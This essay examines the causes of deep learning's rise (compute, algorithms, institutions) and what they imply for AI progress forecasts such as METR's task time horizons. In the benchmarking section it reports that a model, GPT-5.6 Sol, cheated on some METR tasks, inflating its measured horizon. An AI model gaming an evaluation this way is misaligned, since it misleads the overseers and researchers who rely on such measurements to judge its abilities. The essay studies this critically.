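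The compute-centred account better explains the timing. LeNet, the 1989 network that AlexNet closely resembled, had about 10,000 parameters, and graphics chips made it possible to train a network 6,000 times larger. Rival methods could not make nearly as much use of the chips or the images. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By Albanie's account, a typical AI researcher between 1960 and 1990 had a computer that did about a million operations a second. At that speed, the training would have taken some 15,000 years, and no research grant in the 1970s could have made up the difference.

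Yet the two chips were ordinary gaming hardware that any competitor could have bought, so access to compute does not explain why this team won. Andrew Ng and students had shown several years earlier how to speed up neural networks on such chips. Ideas mattered as well as size. In their paper, the three researchers credit a simpler function inside each unit, which made a small test network learn six times faster. They also credit dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples.

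A sociological account begins with the contest. Some 49,000 online workers had labelled Li's pictures, and every entrant faced the same test images. This made the result hard to dismiss, even for people who had no idea why the network worked, and helps to explain how quickly the field adopted neural networks. Perceptron researchers had never had such a test. But, as with Munson's machine, the sociological account cannot explain the score itself. Good benchmark results also don't always persuade researchers to change methods. Neural networks had read MNIST's digits very well since the 1990s, and most researchers carried on with other methods.

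The later growth in compute favours the sociological version more clearly. According to MacKenzie, a typical research project used no more than about eight graphics chips until 2014. Most of the growth came after deep learning's victory, once technology companies had moved in. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. Chips that double in power every two years improve only about 1.4-fold a year. The remaining factor of roughly three came mostly from people deciding to buy more chips, run them for longer and design new ones for neural networks. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at over $6 billion, and spending by Google, Microsoft and Meta at $20 billion or more.

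### Can anyone separate the causes?

Albanie's own history includes a social cause. Moravec called the decades from 1960 to 1990 "the big freeze" because the computing power available to each AI researcher hardly grew, even though hardware kept improving. Albanie, following Moravec, blames funding structures that kept individual research machines small while the number of researchers rose. Moravec's rule about access to faster hardware is therefore partly about budgets.

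So compute may have been necessary for deep learning, while institutions decided who had it, what they spent it on and what counted as success. This leaves open how much each cause contributed, which researchers have tried to measure. By one estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, checked this by removing the main innovations from small models one at a time. Together with others they found in the literature, these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 100. The researchers could explain a factor of 6,930 only when they allowed an innovation's benefit to grow with scale. Most of that larger factor came from the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time.

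Suppose one design's loss falls as compute^(−0.05) and another's as compute^(−0.04), and that they are equal at one unit of compute. To match the first design at C units, the second needs C^1.25 units. At C = 10,000 it needs 100,000, ten times as much. At C = 100 million it needs 10 billion, a hundred times as much. The advantage of the better idea grows with compute, so there is no fixed way to divide the progress between ideas and compute.

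This result counts against both the compute-centred and internalist histories, and it gives institutions a larger role than either does. If the best ideas prove better only at great scale, then those who can afford that scale find out which ideas are best. This is an inference from Gundlach's experiments, which were not about institutions. The experiments also provide little evidence about data, and more data is not always better. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher, told MacKenzie that much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation, and that a model trained on all of it does much worse than one trained on a careful selection.

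### The same question for social scientists

Castelle is at least as critical of social scientists, who for decades wrote little about language technology. Some built simulated societies of artificial people who follow simple rules. These agents might cooperate, trade or move to another neighbourhood, but Castelle has "yet to see them 'speak', even metaphorically". Others analysed large collections of text to measure culture, without asking what people were doing when they wrote it. In 2023, Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants plan, remember and gossip entirely in sentences generated by ChatGPT, and sociologists began to take an interest.

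Austin Kozlowski and James Evans, two sociologists who use such models, say the older simulations took the form they did because realistic actors were too hard to specify. Castelle thinks this plays down sociology's aversion to the idea that language makes up much of social life. As in the larger dispute over deep learning, the disagreement is over whether a missing tool or a community's habits explain what happened. Kozlowski and Evans have a point, since no program before about 2020 could hold much of a conversation, and Castelle concedes that earlier attempts were disappointing.

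Linguistic anthropologists are a better test, because they already believed that language is central to social life and needed no new tool to study the machines that processed it. Yet they rarely mentioned computers. Castelle, Lamoureaux and Weichselbraun examine this neglect in "Language machines". Computer scientists have since sought help with the cultural failings of their models. Castelle notes that their papers increasingly cite linguistic anthropology and the sociologists of conversation, but almost never science and technology studies, one of his own fields.

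## What does the critique imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Castelle has written very little about where AI is going. His 2021 chapter with Roberge mentions that some practitioners saw programs that taught themselves to play Atari video games as a sign of coming superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person. No forecast of Castelle's own has turned up, so any implications for forecasting are inferences.

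There is some reason to think the critique bears on forecasts. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technologies themselves. Their argument is most convincing for the question they study, whether artificial general intelligence would transform society. It is less convincing for narrower questions, such as how long a task a model will be able to complete next year, because anyone can check the answer in a year.

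### How a trend forecast works

A trend forecast assumes that a quantity that has grown at a steady rate will keep growing at that rate. The quantity may be an input, such as the computation used to train leading models, or a result. The best-known measure of results comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks takes the average time of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve of this kind:

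probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding on a half-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for eight hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

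To forecast, one assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every d months:

horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m/d)

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models in November 2026 could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so reaching year-long tasks would take 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach them in the summer of 2028. At seven months, METR's older estimate according to *METR Time Horizons*, they would reach them in early 2030. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, d, and nothing in the formula explains why d has the value it has.

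### When people act on the trend

Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who traced AI's drive for scale to a reading of the field's history, had made a similar argument about computer chips in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The engineer Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, which was later about every two years. No law of physics requires this trend, known as Moore's law, and MacKenzie argued that it was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chipmakers expected their rivals to keep up the pace, so they planned and spent enough to do the same. If most of them had expected the pace to slow, they would have spent less, and it would have slowed.

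The same thing could be happening with AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting METR's chart, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who calls it "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously. But the dates don't fit this idea well. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019, so the trend ran for six years before anyone charted it. *METR Time Horizons* dates the slower growth to the years before 2024, which suggests the acceleration also started before the chart existed.

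People may still have acted on a looser belief that bigger models would be better, as OpenAI's founders did. MacKenzie's argument therefore fits the growth in compute better than the growth in time horizons. A firm that expects to need ten times as many chips can order them, but ordering them does not guarantee that its next model will finish longer tasks. Spending that rests on confidence can stop abruptly if investors lose it, and forecasters would get no warning from the earlier data points.

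Castelle has worked more directly on who spreads such expectations, in the 2024 "super-controversy" study he co-wrote with Marres. In autumn 2021, the Warwick team behind the study asked UK experts which disputes over AI mattered most. They named facial recognition most often, along with corporate research culture and bias in data and machines. About 35 experts met in London in March 2023 to assess five of the disputes, including one over whether large neural networks could lead to artificial general intelligence. *Shifting AI controversies* (Shaping AI, 2023), the team's report on the workshop, describes a "strong influence of promotional industry discourse" on debates in research, the media and policy in Germany, France, the UK and Canada.

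The critique gives readers good reason to ask who is making a forecast and what they are selling, but not to assume that the forecast is too high. A company can exaggerate in its advertising while its products improve quickly. The consultation also shows that critics could spot an important technology early, since large language models, including GPT, were already prominent among the experts' concerns in 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

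### What the tests leave out

Koch and Peterson's history of benchmarks also suggests that a benchmark trend measures progress on whatever a community chose to score. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that revising the tasks showed METR how important it is to define which kinds of task to measure.

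The choice also affects how fast progress looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories had targeted both fields. Both also suit reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) because a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

Even when the tasks are fixed, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It was also running short of long tasks, as only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or longer.

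Another difficulty is that time horizons measure AI ability in human working time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that the Celsius scale does for temperature. The exponential growth is in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time, and ability itself may have grown more or less smoothly than that.

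Data from inside the laboratories suggest that the gap between tests and ordinary work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that models complete at 80 per cent reliability for staff at OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. They come from an index of other benchmarks rather than METR's own tests, and Naam acknowledges that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible. These problems could explain part of the gap, but much of it would remain unexplained.

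METR has since tried to score some of the skills it used to leave out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November tests of skills that matter for AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So judgement is improving too, although nobody has reliably measured how fast. The inference from Koch and Peterson holds for the level of ability, which clearly does not carry over from one kind of work to another. It is weaker for growth in ability, because METR has found similar exponential trends in several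 other fields, starting from different levels.

### Forgotten failures

A history that leaves out failed research programmes makes progress look more inevitable than it was. Suppose ten programmes improve steadily for five years, and then nine stall. Someone who later studies only the survivor sees an unbroken trend and may conclude that such trends can be trusted. But in the fifth year, a person betting on one of the ten would have had a one in ten chance of picking the survivor. In AI, Cyc and artificial life were among the programmes that stalled.

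Castelle's critique is a strong argument against forecasts that rely on a particular method. It is a weaker argument against METR's trend, which follows the leading models whatever their design. If one method stalls and another overtakes it, the trend continues. Selection bias can still affect which chart people choose to extrapolate, because a measure that flattened out years ago would attract little attention today.

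The symmetry principle requires looking at forecasts that promised too little as well as those that promised too much. Many of the latter are famous, such as the 1970 prediction in *Life* of human-level machines within eight years. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from January 2026 that was too low. The best model on METR's tasks then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40 hours.

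Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. By November, models had reached a working week, about 40 hours, though on a partly new set of tasks. A critic who collected only the overconfident forecasts would leave out failures, just as the hero stories do.

### The forecasters' reply

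Forecasters can answer that a trend may predict well even if everyone is wrong about its causes. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, without knowing what an eclipse was. METR's trend also held up when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grew with the length of the task could change the slope, for instance if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to rule this out.

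Forecasters can also point out that social causes speed progress up as easily as they slow it down. The loss of money and researchers held neural networks back in the 1970s. In the 2020s, rivalry between rich companies and their decision to concentrate on programming and mathematics sped progress up. Castelle's critique doesn't imply that progress will be slower than the trend.

Both replies are right, but the first has a limit. Companies respond to forecasts about AI, unlike the Moon, which astronomers' predictions don't affect, and the conditions behind the trend can change. *METR Time Horizons* takes this into account and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A laboratory that raises that share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent can spend fifty times as much on reinforcement learning without a bigger budget,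 but after that it can at most double the share. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

The use of AI in AI research could have the opposite effect. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from the same month, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, part of the growth now has a cause that hardly existed when the trend began. To judge which effect will be larger, a forecaster needs to know who is spending how much, and on which methods. A sociological history can help with that, although it does not supply the numbers.

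### From "can only struggle" to "existence proof"

Castelle's record on what models can do is mixed. In 2021, Roberge and Castelle wrote that models "can only struggle" with meaning that depends on context. That was a reasonable description of the models of the time, but it was wrong about what such models could ever do. By the end of 2026, language models hold long conversations and complete software tasks that take a skilled person a week. Such tasks depend on context throughout. METR's typical example is repairing a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

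Five years later, Castelle wrote that simulations built on language models may provide "an existence proof" that language is social action. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something is possible, often by producing an example. Here the example is the simulated town of Smallville, which shows that a program can produce recognisable social behaviour using language alone. It is weaker evidence about people, because the model had learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe, plan and argue about their social lives. Smallville's makers were also cautious, comparing its inhabitants to animated Disney characters, believable but without genuine agency.

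The argument changed considerably from the 2021 chapter, which used meaning in context as a reason to expect models to fail, to the 2026 article, which uses their success as evidence for a theory of meaning. The article does not cite the chapter. The change is at least consistent with Rheinberger's view of science, in which experiments can overturn researchers' expectations.

In his 2026 article, Castelle is also more careful about limits. He names two differences between models and people: models have no bodies, and they do not update their weights after every interaction. He calls the second problem, known as continual learning, "as-yet-unsurmounted", which leaves open the possibility that someone will solve it.

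METR's results don't show how much either difference matters. The tasks are all done on a computer, so they don't test whether having a body helps. METR also compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers, who know little about a project when they start. An employee of ten years has learned from the project itself, whereas a model with fixed weights has to get the same knowledge from notes or instructions each time. Continual learning should therefore matter most in work that relies on long experience with a project, which METR's chart covers least. It may explain some of the gap that Naam found inside OpenAI and Google, but those figures are not enough to separate it from other causes, such as vaguer instructions.
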